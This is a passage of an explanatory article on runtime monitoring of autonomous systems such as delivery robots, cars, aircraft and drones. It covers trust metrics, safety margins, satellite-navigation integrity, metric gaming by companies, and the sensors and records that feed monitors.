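# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems: live measures of trustworthiness and their cost in speed

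## What is runtime monitoring, and why is testing not enough?

Runtime monitoring means checking the behaviour of a machine or program against stated limits while it works, and raising an alarm or triggering a response when a limit is crossed. The component that does the checking is a runtime monitor. Engineers fit them to aircraft, cars, robots and, more recently, software agents built on language models. A simple, old example is the watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts a computer when the computer stops sending it a regular signal.

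The need is greatest in autonomous systems. Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, define autonomy as the capability to achieve a set of coordinated goals without human intervention while adapting to changes in the environment. A thermostat or a lift doesn't meet this definition, because it has one simple goal that a fixed control rule can achieve. Autonomy does not require machine learning. *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, by Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, gives a rule-based autopilot as an example of a system with autonomy but no AI, and a recommendation engine as an example of one with AI but no autonomy.

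A delivery robot that carries groceries along city pavements, for example, plans a route, steers around pedestrians and chooses when to cross the road. Starship Technologies, one of the larger makers, has several thousand of these robots around the world. An office team can take control of a robot when something goes wrong, but nobody watches each one all the time. Pepe Aaviksoo, the company's head of operations, said in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* that doing so would be neither physically possible nor economically sustainable. Any check on the robot therefore has to be automatic for most of its journey.

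The check is meant to establish trustworthiness, which is how far people can rely on the robot for a stated task under stated conditions. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on it, and the two can easily differ. A pedestrian who has watched the robot stop a hundred times may step in front of it on an icy slope where it cannot stop, and a neighbour who has seen one video of a crash may refuse to let it near the house. Máté and colleagues argue that trust can follow trustworthiness only where people have some way of assessing the system, and they build their model on two pillars, the ability to do the job dependably and the "assessability" of that ability. Monitoring affects both, because it can prevent some failures and it produces numbers that an operator or a regulator can inspect. A trust metric is a number computed from observations and used as evidence of trustworthiness.

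### The monitoring loop

Suppose the robot is waiting at the kerb of a road 8 metres wide, with no traffic light, while a bus approaches. (The figures that follow are illustrative.)

The monitor first observes, using radar, that the bus is 60 metres away and travelling at 10 metres a second. The robot's own crossing speed is 1.5 metres a second. Next, the monitor estimates the safety margin, which no sensor measures directly. This is the time between the robot finishing its crossing and the bus arriving. The robot needs 8 / 1.5 = 5.3 seconds to cross and the bus will arrive in 60 / 10 = 6 seconds, so the margin is 0.7 seconds. The monitor then compares the margin with a limit. If the engineers have set a minimum of 2 seconds, 0.7 is too little.

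A single low reading might be noise, so the monitor uses a separate rule to decide whether to raise an alarm. For example, the rule might require three low readings in a row. If an alarm is raised, the system holds the robot at the kerb, calls the office team, or hands control to a fallback, which is a simpler or more cautious behaviour. The monitor records the readings, the computed margin, the alarm and the robot's action, each with a time, so that engineers can work out afterwards whether the alarm was right. The loop repeats perhaps ten times a second.

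The loop can go wrong in several ways. A false alarm is one raised when nothing is wrong, as when the radar mistakes a reflection from a parked van for a moving bus and the robot waits beside an empty road. A missed detection is a failure that triggers no alarm in time, as when a lorry hides the bus, the estimated margin looks large, and the robot sets off. Detection delay is the time between the start of a problem and the alarm. With ten readings a second, waiting for two more readings after the first low one delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, in which the bus travels 2 metres.

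Tuning the monitor to reduce one of these errors increases another. Raising the limit from 2 seconds to 4 catches more dangerous crossings but also makes the robot wait at more safe ones. Requiring five low readings instead of three filters out more noise but lengthens the delay. Reducing all the errors together requires better sensors or better estimates.

### Testing, proof and checks in operation

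Engineers have other ways of gathering evidence about the robot, and the names are close enough to cause confusion.

Testing before release means running the robot, or a simulation of it, in chosen situations and observing the result. It can reveal failures nobody expected, but it covers only the situations that someone tried. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that every possible behaviour of a model of the system satisfies a requirement. The proof covers cases that no tester would reach, but it applies only to the model and depends on the model's assumptions about the world. Formal verification also scales badly to large systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports severe difficulties in applying it directly to foundation models, the very large neural networks that some robots now use for perception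 and planning. This is partly because of the models' size and partly because nobody can write down exactly what "correctly recognises a pedestrian" means for every possible image.

Runtime verification checks only the run in progress. Engineers write a requirement in a precise language, for instance that the robot never enters the roadway unless the pedestrian signal has been green throughout the previous half second. A tool turns the requirement into a small program that reads events from the running robot and returns a verdict at each step. This takes far less work than proving that the robot always meets the requirement, but it doesn't show that the robot will meet it on future runs.

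Runtime assurance adds the ability to override the main controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial for control engineers, describes a safety filter that sits between the main controller and the machine, monitors the machine's state and intervenes when necessary. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses *u*<sub>des</sub> for the command the main controller proposes and *u*<sub>act</sub> for the command the filter issues, which the machine carries out. The two are identical unless safety requires a change. The main controller can be fast, learned and unproven because the safety argument rests on the filter, which is smaller and simpler.

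Runtime monitoring is the broad term for all observation of this kind, including measurements without a pass or fail result, such as how often a robot asks for help.

### Why evidence gathered before release can lapse

On a Monday evening in October 2026, a Starship robot entered a junction in Tallinn against a red light, according to the city's transport company. A bus driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026) quotes Aaviksoo as saying that Starship's robots had made 11 million autonomous deliveries over 24 million kilometres and had crossed that junction successfully more than 4,000 times.

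If none of the 4,000 crossings went wrong and each carried the same independent chance *p* of failure, the largest *p* compatible with the record at 95% confidence solves (1 − *p*)<sup>4000</sup> = 0.05. That gives roughly 3/4000, or one failure in about 1,300 crossings, which is not very reassuring for a junction that robots use every day. The bound also depends heavily on the assumption that every crossing is alike. El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* reports Aaviksoo's explanation that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, and that the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from where the robot stood. If, say, only one crossing in ten took place in comparable darkness, the relevant record shrinks to 400 crossings and the bound rises to about one failure in 130.

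Test evidence most obviously lapses when a system operates in conditions that the tests did not cover. A related problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or calibrate a learned component and the data it receives in use. For example, the error rate of a pedestrian detector trained on summer streets changes in snow, even though its code stays the same. Zheng and colleagues add that a good benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole machine would fail safely under such a shift, because errors and lost information pass from perception to planning to the wheels.

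Hardware also ages. Aaviksoo also said that the Tallinn robot's light sensor had not worked properly, though it is unclear whether wear, a defect or the design was to blame. According to a company description reproduced in *CostNav* (2025), staff clean the robots every morning, maintain them regularly and run diagnostic tests on each one before dispatch. But the results of a morning test can be out of date within hours, because a lens that was clean in the morning may be muddy by noon.

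Software updates also limit how much past testing can show. Sifakis and Harel point out that makers of autonomous vehicles can modify critical software over the air, contrary to standard engineering practice. Starship says its remedy for the Tallinn accident is mainly a change of software. That is sensible, but it means the robots that cross the junction next month will run somewhat different software from those that crossed it 4,000 times. How much of the old record still applies depends on what the update changed. For systems that go on learning after release, the problem is permanent, which is why much of the work that Máté and colleagues reviewed calls for verification throughout a system's life instead of a single certificate at the start.

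Sifakis and Harel see a more basic difficulty. Traditional risk analysis assumes that engineers can list the causes of danger at the design stage and build in a countermeasure for each, but Sifakis and Harel think a city street has too many for that. They describe a trend away from correctness at design time and towards checks in operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives a more practical reason for these checks. Methods for verifying new kinds of controller have historically arrived years or decades after the controllers, and a safety filter lets engineers use the new controllers sooner.

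### The case against relying on monitors

That last argument should worry a cautious reader, because it justifies releasing a system that nobody has fully verified on the grounds that it has a monitor. A monitor checks only what someone thought to specify. For example, a robot can roll into a glass door with every measure inside its limit if no engineer wrote a requirement about glass doors.

A written requirement also does not help when the observation it relies on is false. "Do not cross on red" is surely one of the first rules anyone would write for a delivery robot. Starship attributed the Tallinn accident to a problem with reading the signals, and a monitor that used the same faulty reading would not have detected a violation. An independent observation, such as a radar measurement of approaching traffic, might have helped. But Aaviksoo also said that the absence of vehicles approaching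 the robot may have influenced its decision to cross, so even the radar check would have depended on detecting the bus early enough.

Engineers find such gaps by testing. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes trials of a park-cleaning robot on an artificial lawn in Stuttgart. The robot detected most objects but missed the leg of a charcoal grill. Its camera had no safety rating, and the miss led to a fuller assessment of the bumper, which did have one. The panel also noted that the robot, which aimed for 0.3 metres a second when driving itself, went faster under remote control and then exceeded the acceptable impact force. A speed monitor that ran only in autonomous mode would have missed this, and a team could easily build one that way if it assumed that a human driver needs no monitoring.

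Monitors depend on testing for their design. In the scheme that Zheng and colleagues propose, tests before release supply the list of known failure modes and calibrate the monitor's thresholds. A company that cuts its testing because it has a monitor will therefore end up with a worse monitor. Sifakis and Harel have doubts about design-time analysis, but they hold that simulation and testing remain the only realistic way to judge an autonomous system as a whole. I think the Stuttgart trials show that they are right. Their view is compatible with monitoring, because testing can reveal a kind of failure before it hurts anyone, and a monitor can catch that kind of failure when it recurs in use.

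### Three timescales

How quickly a monitor must work depends on the problem it must detect. During a manoeuvre, such as crossing a road or avoiding a child, it has from milliseconds to a few seconds. Sifakis and Harel put the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting at around a tenth of a second for safe driving. Checks this fast have to run on the robot, because a remote operator has little chance of understanding the scene in time.

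Within a task, the timescale is minutes to hours. Starship's totals imply an average of about 2.2 kilometres per delivery, which at walking pace takes somewhat under half an hour, or well over ten thousand control cycles. A battery draining too fast, a wheel that slips more and more, or repeated calls for help may be harmless in any one cycle but still mean that the robot should not finish the trip. With enough staff, people can take part in monitoring at this speed. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a field study in Seoul, describes an area where two to five robots typically worked at a time while a company employee monitored them remotely. A company with thousands of robots needs an automatic measure to pick out the few that need a person's attention.

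Across a fleet, the timescale is weeks to months because serious events are rare. In March 2026, delivery robots from two companies broke glass panels in Chicago bus shelters within days of each other. Coco Robotics, one of the operators, said it was the first time in more than a million miles that one of its robots had hit such a structure, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. With one collision in a million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in 40 million miles to one in 180,000. Narrowing that range requires more miles and a record of any collisions. After the Tallinn crash, the head of road safety at Estonia's Transport Administration told ERR News that the agency had no registered accidents in which delivery robots caused human casualties, but that some may have occurred without being reported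 to the police.

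## Which live measurements indicate trustworthiness?

Crashes are too rare to guide a monitor, so engineers look for quantities that change from second to second or trip to trip. A robot produces thousands of these, but very few are trust metrics. Motor temperature, for example, becomes evidence of trustworthiness only when someone has worked out which claim about the robot it helps to test and what should happen when it is too high.

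*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, lists what an engineer should specify for each condition a monitor watches: the assumption or constraint at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the limit, the response and its deadline, and the person or component with authority to resolve the event.

The deadline for an alarm is easy to overlook. Suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards the kerb, where it must stop if its crossing margin is under 2 seconds. Moving at 1.5 metres a second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.75 metres to stop. It travels another 0.3 metres during the 0.2 seconds that the alarm rule takes to confirm a low reading. The first low reading therefore has to come at least 1.05 metres before the kerb. An alarm that starts half a metre before the kerb would be correct but too late for the robot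 to stop in time.

The safety standard UL 4600 requires developers of automated vehicles to look systematically for violations of their safety claims, using safety performance indicators. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain that each indicator is a metric with a threshold, attached to one claim in the written argument that the vehicle is safe. When the metric crosses the threshold, that claim is in doubt. The share of parcels that arrive on time is not a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it. The practice is still young. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) reports finding no published template for building such indicators into a safety argument.

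Finding a signal that the machine can observe live is often the hard part. Herd and Heinemann use the example of a neural network that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In tests before release, it detected 2,334 of 2,440 cones (95.7%). Their live indicator calculates the share of cones within a set distance that the network missed in each video frame, and counts a violation if that share is too high. They ran this in a driving simulator, which supplies the true position of every cone, but a car on a real motorway lacks that information and so cannot count the cones it has missed.

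Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, give the example of a pedestrian on a crossing. The safety engineers want to monitor the probability that the car fails to detect the pedestrian, but nothing on board can measure it directly. The specialists who built the detector therefore offer substitutes, such as the network's uncertainty, the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. Most live trust metrics are substitutes of this kind, so their value depends on how closely they track the quantity they replace.

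### Safety margins and time to collision

Safety margins are the most direct measures because they show how close a system is to something going wrong. The best-known margin in traffic is time to collision, the time until two vehicles touch if both keep their present speed and direction. For a car following another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 20-metre gap closing at 5 metres a second gives a time to collision of 4 seconds. A radar can measure the gap and the closing speed many times a second, and the warning comes before any harm.

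Time to collision can miss cars that are much too close together. If two cars are 5 metres apart and both travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h), the closing speed is zero, so the time to collision has no finite value and a monitor that relies on it raises no alarm. If the front car brakes and the rear car then brakes equally hard, the rear car needs a gap equal to its speed multiplied by its reaction time. That is 25 metres for a reaction time of one second, while a 5-metre gap allows only 0.2 seconds.

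Time to collision also overstates the time left once the front car starts braking, because the formula assumes constant speeds. If the front car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, then after 0.2 seconds the gap has shrunk to 4.88 metres and the closing speed is 1.2 metres per second, which gives a time to collision of about 4 seconds. But if the rear car takes a full second to react, the cars collide 1.3 seconds after the braking began, which is only 1.1 seconds after that measurement.

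Engineers can address this weakness by adding a second metric, time headway, which is the gap between the cars divided by the rear car's speed. Here it is 5 / 25 = 0.2 seconds, so a limit of 2 seconds would have triggered an alarm long before anyone braked. Headway can also miss a danger. A car travelling at 30 metres a second, 60 metres behind a stationary lorry, has a headway of exactly 2 seconds and passes the check, although it needs 75 metres to stop at the same braking rate. Its time to collision is also 2 seconds, which a limit of 4 seconds would catch, so a sensible monitor computes both metrics. Robustness values extend the idea of a margin to almost any rule, using signed numbers to measure by how much a signal meets or breaks a written requirement.

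### Uncertainty, progress, health and interventions

Other kinds of metrics track the condition of the system, and they differ in how early they can reveal a problem. Herd and Heinemann, following UL 4600, distinguish leading indicators, which give warning before harm occurs, from lagging indicators, which record outcomes.

One example of a leading indicator is the number of low-confidence classifications, an uncertainty measure for learned components. If a detector normally reports low confidence in one frame out of a hundred and that rises to ten in a hundred, the robot can slow down before it misses a person. The metric fails when the network is confident but wrong.

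Task progress is a slower signal. A delivery robot that has repeatedly replanned its route and spent fifty minutes on a half-hour trip may not have broken any rule. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists repeated replanning and prolonged tasks among the signs that safety margins are shrinking, along with declining grasp quality in robots that handle objects. These are weak leading indicators, since a street market can delay a robot that is working properly. They are better for alerting an operator than for stopping the robot.

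Measures of hardware and timing are usually easier to interpret, because engineers know what the values should be. One simple measure is the age of the newest camera image. If the image is 0.4 seconds old and the robot is moving towards a stationary obstacle at 1.5 metres a second, the obstacle is 0.6 metres closer than it appears. Schubert and colleagues cite the robotaxi company Zoox, whose "robot monitor" is meant to maintain an overall assessment of the health of the vehicle's hardware and software. Health measures usually reveal faults before they cause harm, but only faults that some sensor or counter can register. For example, checking the age of images would not detect a muddy lens if the camera still delivered every image on time.

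Interventions can be a lagging or a leading indicator, depending on the claim being assessed. Herd and Heinemann list interventions by human drivers as lagging, along with accidents and system failures. That fits the claim that the robot can complete a trip alone, because each intervention is itself a failure. The robot survey treats a rising frequency of interventions as an early sign of trouble. If the claim is that the fleet will not injure anyone, this is reasonable, because most interventions are harmless events that come before a possible injury, and a rise from two to six per hundred trips is a useful warning. Accident counts are lagging under either claim, but they are still needed to check whether the leading indicators predict anything.

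### How satellite navigation monitors itself

Aviation has a trust metric that meets every requirement on the checklist. It is an upper bound on the error in a satellite receiver's position. The receiver computes its position from the travel time of radio signals, and a drifting satellite clock or a disturbed upper atmosphere, among other things, can make the result wrong. The receiver computes a bound because measuring the error itself would require knowing the true position.

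The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) describes how EGNOS, a European service that supplements GPS, helps aircraft bound their position error. Ground stations at precisely known positions observe the GPS satellites. The system calculates corrections for errors in the satellites' orbits and clocks and for errors caused by the atmosphere, along with a bound on the error that remains after each correction. Geostationary satellites relay the corrections and bounds to the aircraft. The receiver combines the bounds with the geometry of the satellites in view to calculate horizontal and vertical protection levels, which are distances that its position error in each direction should almost never exceed.

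"Almost never" typically means about once in ten million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that corresponds to 5.33 standard deviations, so a receiver whose vertical error has a standard deviation of 5 metres has a vertical protection level of about 27 metres.

The receiver then compares the protection level with the alert limit, which is the largest error that the manoeuvre can tolerate. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on checking satellite positions, gives alert limits of 40 metres horizontally and 35 metres vertically for LPV-200, an approach in which satellite guidance can bring an aircraft down to 200 feet (about 60 metres) before the pilot must see the runway or climb away. With a vertical protection level of 27 metres, the approach can go ahead. If a disturbed atmosphere raises the standard deviation to 7 metres, the protection level rises to 37 metres and the service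 counts as unavailable, even if the true error at that moment is 2 metres.

The bound can be wrong, and the requirements limit how often. Integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the crew isn't warned within the time to alert. For LPV-200, this risk must stay below 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per approach, or one in five million, and the time to alert is 6 seconds from the moment the position goes out of tolerance. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* divides this into 5.2 seconds for the supplementary system and 0.8 seconds for the display. An airliner on a normal descent drops roughly 20 metres in 6 seconds.

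A separate requirement, continuity, limits how often the guidance may drop out. The allowed probability of an interruption is 8 × 10<sup>−6</sup> in every 15 seconds, or about one in 12,500 over a two-and-a-half-minute approach. The requirements therefore allow interruptions to be 400 times as frequent as undetected dangerous errors. This ratio is sensible because a pilot who loses guidance can climb away, while a pilot with false guidance may fly into the ground.

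The International Civil Aviation Organization sets the standards behind these figures, and national authorities copy them into their own rules. For instance, the Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *Memorandum Circular No. 05-2020* (2020) lists the same values of integrity risk, time to alert and continuity for the closely related Category I approach. Makers of delivery robots have no comparable table of figures.

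### Which assumptions learned systems lack

The satellite metric works because several convenient facts hold, and a neural network that looks for pedestrians enjoys hardly any of them.

Position error is a distance in metres, and ground stations at known positions can measure it continuously. But nobody can write down what correct recognition means for every possible image, as Zheng and colleagues pointed out about foundation models, and no city has a network of stations that measures where each pedestrian is.

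The calculation also assumes that ordinary errors stay within a known distribution. *Advanced RAIM* says that real errors are not necessarily normally distributed, and relies on finding a normal distribution wide enough to bound them. Engineers can check that assumption against long records from the same satellites. But a pedestrian detector faces distribution shift, so a bound that holds in one city may fail in another.

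The method needs a complete list of larger faults, with a probability for each. Inside GNSS's *What commitments have the various constellation providers made to GNSS users* approximates the probability that a satellite is faulty at a given moment as its fault rate multiplied by the average duration of a fault. Suppose a satellite develops a fault once in 100,000 hours and stays faulty for one hour. Its probability of being faulty is then 10<sup>−5</sup>. A learned detector does not fail at an hourly rate like this. If it cannot recognise a person carrying a mattress, it may fail every time such a person appears, and engineers would not have listed that fault in advance.

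Agreement between two measurements is good evidence that both are right only if their errors are independent. *Advanced RAIM* gives the example of two measurements of the same position, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. If one reads 0 and the other 10, their difference is about 7 times its standard deviation of √2, which is far too large to be chance, so at least one measurement is faulty. But if both are wrong by the same amount, their difference stays small and the check misses the fault. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs can easily be wrong in the same way, and a monitor that compares them will then report agreement.

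Satellite navigation also has shared faults. The chapter reports two occasions when a fault affected many satellites in the Russian GLONASS system at once. In the worst case, such a fault produces readings that agree with one another but give a false position. Aviation guards against this by comparing one country's satellites with another's. Different organisations run them, so a simultaneous fault in both is very unlikely. The closest equivalent for a robot is comparing radar readings with camera readings.

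Deliberate interference also weakens the guarantee, because an attack is not a random fault with a known rate. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* describes jamming and spoofing (broadcasting false signals) as a significant concern over the past decade.

A delivery robot also cannot adopt the aviation metric just by fitting an EGNOS receiver. The European Union states the service's performance for a clear sky, with nothing blocking the view more than 5 degrees above the horizon. Among buildings, reflected signals can shift the position by a few tens of metres, and EGNOS cannot correct this error because its cause is local. Even without this error, a horizontal alert limit of 40 metres would be of little use on a pavement 2 metres wide.

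### When a metric becomes a target

A sound metric can become unreliable once people have a reason to improve the number, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The standard example in this field is the disengagement count from tests of automated vehicles, which records how often the automation gives up control or the test driver takes over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles devised a disengagement rate to track the vehicles' performance.

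In *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) object that the disengagement rate ignores how difficult the surroundings were and how well the car drove between disengagements. A company can also lower the rate by choosing its routes, hours and weather. In an invented example, a car disengages once every 500 kilometres in the city and once every 10,000 on the motorway. A company that drives 10,000 kilometres on each records 21 disengagements, or one every 950 kilometres. The next year it drives the same total with only 2,000 kilometres in the city and expects about 6, or one every 3,400 kilometres. The published rate improves more than threefold without any change to the car.

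Pressure to reduce the number of takeovers can also make the tests more dangerous. A cautious test driver who takes over at the first doubt prevents accidents but raises the count, so drivers have a reason to wait longer if their company wants few takeovers. Uncertainty metrics have a similar problem, because a team told to reduce low-confidence classifications can do so by training a network to report high confidence in everything.

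Gyagenda and Roth propose scoring each capability against a stated requirement. Their reliability score is the permitted variance of the error divided by the measured variance, or zero if the measured variance is larger. If the rules allow a standard deviation of 20 centimetres in lane position and the car achieves 10, the score is 20² / 10² = 4. This improves on counting disengagements because it ties the score to a requirement, but it still leaves an incentive to measure on straight, dry roads.

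Satellite navigation is harder to manipulate in this way because its requirements conflict. If a provider shrank its protection levels to keep the service available more often, more errors would exceed them, and receivers at known positions would detect this. If it inflated them to be safe, it would miss the availability requirement of at least 99%. Disengagement rates could also be harder to manipulate if companies published them by road type and weather, alongside the rate of near misses. A driver who waited longer before taking over would then lower the disengagement rate but raise the rate of near misses.

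## Which sensors and records supply the measurements?

The robot at the kerb calculated its 0.7-second margin from the distance and speed of a bus. A sensor picked up a signal, a clock timestamped the reading, software estimated the bus's position and speed, and a message carried the estimate to the monitor. Each step can add error or delay.

### From the bus to the monitor

A radar measures distance by timing a radio wave's round trip and speed by the shift in the wave's frequency. In this example, an error in speed affects the margin more than an error in distance. If the bus is 59 metres away instead of 60, the margin shrinks by 0.1 seconds. If it is travelling at 11 metres a second instead of 10, it arrives in 5.45 seconds and the margin falls from 0.7 seconds to 0.1.

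*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists the ways a sensor can fail, including bias, drift, dropout, dirt, misalignment and wrong timestamps. Gradual faults are especially hard to detect because the readings stay plausible. Any monitor can detect that a dead radar has stopped sending data, but a mounting bracket that bends slightly with every bump shifts the readings a little at a time.

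The timestamp should give the moment of measurement. If the software instead stamps a reading when it arrives, 0.2 seconds later, the bus is already 2 metres closer than its recorded position and the computed margin is 0.2 seconds too large. With a correct timestamp, the software can compensate for the delay by moving the bus's estimated position forward along its path.

The next step, state estimation, turns noisy readings into a position and a speed. An ordinary camera doesn't measure speed, so the software has to infer it from changes in position. Suppose the camera gives ten positions a second, each with a random error of standard deviation 1 metre. The speed computed from two neighbouring positions then has a standard deviation of √2 / 0.1 = 14 metres a second, which is more than the speed of the bus. Fitting a straight line through eleven positions, which span one second, cuts this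 to about 0.95 metres a second. But the fitted line estimates the speed half a second ago, so if the bus is accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, the estimate is on average 0.5 metres a second too low. Better methods, such as the Kalman filter, combine each reading with a prediction of the motion, but they also involve a trade-off between noise and lag.

Messages between programs on the robot usually take a few milliseconds. The average can hide dangerous delays, so the robot survey recommends that engineers also examine the slowest messages and the missed deadlines. If 99 messages take 20 milliseconds each and one takes 500, the average is about 25 milliseconds, but the bus travels 5 metres while the monitor waits for the slow one.

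Sending the data to a remote computer adds delays from the uplink, the queue, the remote computation and the downlink to those from sensing and actuation, according to *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (Ali, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that fast, safety-critical loops usually need to stay on the machine or close to it, and that remote computers suit slower work such as coordinating a fleet.

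### What each sensor measures

The figures below are typical, and individual products vary widely.

| Sensor | What it measures | Updates per second | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour in each direction | 10–60 | Darkness, glare, fog, a dirty lens |
| Radar | Distance, direction and closing speed | 10–20 | Stray reflections from metal, coarse detail |
| Lidar (laser ranging) | Distance to many separate points | 10–20 | Fog, heavy rain, snow, glass, very dark surfaces |
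| Inertial sensor | Acceleration and rotation | 100–1,000 | Vibration, temperature changes, accumulated error |
| Satellite receiver | Position, velocity and time | 1–10 | Tall buildings, tunnels, radio interference |

Fog scatters a lidar's laser light but barely affects a car radar, because fog droplets are about a hundredth of a millimetre across, which is larger than the laser's wavelength but far smaller than the radar's 4-millimetre waves. The radar's longer waves also make its detail coarser, so it may not distinguish a person standing beside a parked van from the van itself.

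Inertial sensors work in darkness, fog and tunnels, but position estimates based on them become less accurate over time. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × *t*<sup>2</sup> metres after *t* seconds, which is half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Engineers therefore combine inertial sensors with satellite positioning, which updates less often but doesn't drift. The inertial sensor fills the gaps between satellite fixes, and each fix corrects the accumulated error. The protection levels described earlier bound the error of the satellite position.

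A vehicle's speed can be tied to the limits of its sensors. UN Regulation No. 157 does this for automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself until it prompts the driver to take over. The text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets a minimum forward detection range for each top speed: 46 metres at 60 km/h, 60 metres at 80 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. These figures assume braking at 5 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres per second, the car needs 36.1² / (2 × 5) = 130 metres to stop. The other 20 metres allow about half a second between the obstacle coming into range and full braking.

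The regulation also requires the car to adapt its speed when the actual detection range shrinks. If fog cuts the range from 150 metres to 60, the same figures allow only 80 km/h. The manufacturer must provide evidence that wear and ageing won't bring the range below the minimum during the system's lifetime. Detection range is therefore a useful trust metric in itself, if the car can estimate it while driving.

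### Why shared sensors mean shared blind spots

A monitor that uses the main system's sensors can still catch a planning mistake, such as a path towards a pedestrian the camera has detected. But it also receives the same false readings, as the Tallinn example showed.

Even a small overlap between the causes of failure in the main system and its monitor makes a joint failure much more likely. Suppose the main system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100. If the failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100,000 encounters. If a tenth of the main system's misses instead have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as low sun, the probability of a joint miss rises to 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about one in 9,200, which is about eleven times as high.

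A second sensor may not be independent of the first. According to the robot survey, different sensors can share a clock, a power supply, a processor or a calibration procedure. Mud on a panel can also impair both a radar and a camera behind it. Engineers have to check each machine for these shared dependencies.

When two independent sensors disagree, averaging their readings can be the worst response. If the radar reports an obstacle at 20 metres and the camera reports a clear path for 100 metres, an average of 60 metres is wrong whichever sensor is right. The survey recommends weighing the risk or restricting the robot's operation instead. Slowing down until the readings agree may prevent a collision if the radar is right, and otherwise delays the robot by a few seconds.

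### Tracking from outside

Sensors outside the machine can help cover blind spots that no on-board sensor can. A camera or radar on a pole at a junction could detect a bus that a lorry hides from the robot, and send its position by radio. Some traffic lights can also broadcast their current phase. A robot that received this signal would not have to judge a lamp's colour against a lit billboard, which may be what went wrong in Tallinn. However, roadside equipment helps only where a city has installed it, and its clock and map must match the robot's.

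Aircraft broadcast their positions through ADS-B (automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast). In the United States, an aircraft that must carry the equipment has to transmit its position at least once a second, along with codes for the accuracy and integrity of that position. The rules allow up to 2 seconds between measurement and transmission, and the equipment must correct the position for all but at most 0.6 seconds of that delay. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers 150 metres in 0.6 seconds.

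The word "dependent" means that the position comes from the aircraft's own navigation equipment. A ground monitor that only reads the broadcasts therefore reproduces any error in the aircraft's receiver. Radar and multilateration provide independent checks. In multilateration, several ground stations compare the arrival times of one transmission to compute where it came from. A one-microsecond difference in arrival time corresponds to 300 metres of path, so the stations need very accurate clocks.

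Remote identification is a similar system for drones. US rules require most drones to broadcast an identifier, their position, altitude and velocity, and the location of the control station or take-off point. For drones with the function built in, the broadcast position must be within 100 feet (about 30 metres) of the true one 95% of the time, and no more than a second old.

A monitor can compare this position with the drone's filed route, but the permitted error limits how reliably it can detect a deviation. Suppose the approved corridor extends 50 metres on each side of the route, and a stray drone could move sideways at 15 metres a second. If the monitor allows 30 metres for position error and 15 for movement during the delay, it would have to raise an alarm when the drone appears only 5 metres off its route, which would cause constant false alarms. A workable check needs a wider corridor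 or better data, such as the detailed telemetry a drone sends to its operator. Under an open sky, satellite positions are also usually much more accurate than the limit requires.

The European Union's rules for U-space, its system for managing drone traffic, describe a conformance monitoring service of this kind. It alerts the operator when a drone exceeds the deviation limits in its flight authorisation, and warns other operators nearby and air traffic control. The service relies on drones reporting their own positions, so detecting one that doesn't requires radar, cameras or radio direction finding on the ground.

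### Signals inside the machine

External tracking can show that a robot has stopped, but the reason is usually inside. Many robots use ROS 2, an open-source framework in which software components publish messages on named channels called topics. A monitor can subscribe to a topic and receive the same messages as the other components, without any change to the program that publishes them. If the planner normally publishes a path every 100 milliseconds, the monitor can raise an alarm after a gap of 300. (For software agents, the equivalent source is a trace of messages and tool calls.)

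The monitor receives only what the components publish. If a detector publishes a list of pedestrians but not its confidence in each one, no subscriber can compute an uncertainty metric from that topic. The robot survey therefore recommends that engineers design these interfaces for monitoring, so that sensors report their health, calibration and the age of their data, and controllers report tracking error and remaining actuator capacity. Some topics also allow the network to drop messages under load, so the monitor may lose data when the robot is busiest.

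Most modern processors also have counters for events such as completed instructions and failed lookups in fast memory. If the planner normally takes 40 milliseconds and now takes 90, a timer reveals the slowdown, and a jump in failed lookups suggests that another program is competing for memory. Neither measurement shows whether the planned path is safe.

Software monitors on the main computer stop when that computer freezes, so engineers often put the most important checks on a separate chip with its own clock and power supply. This chip can read the wheel sensors directly and cut power to the motors. Some safety processors also run two cores in lockstep, with a circuit that compares their outputs. This catches a random hardware fault in one core, but it can't catch a programming error, because both cores run the same faulty code.

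### Recorders that the law requires

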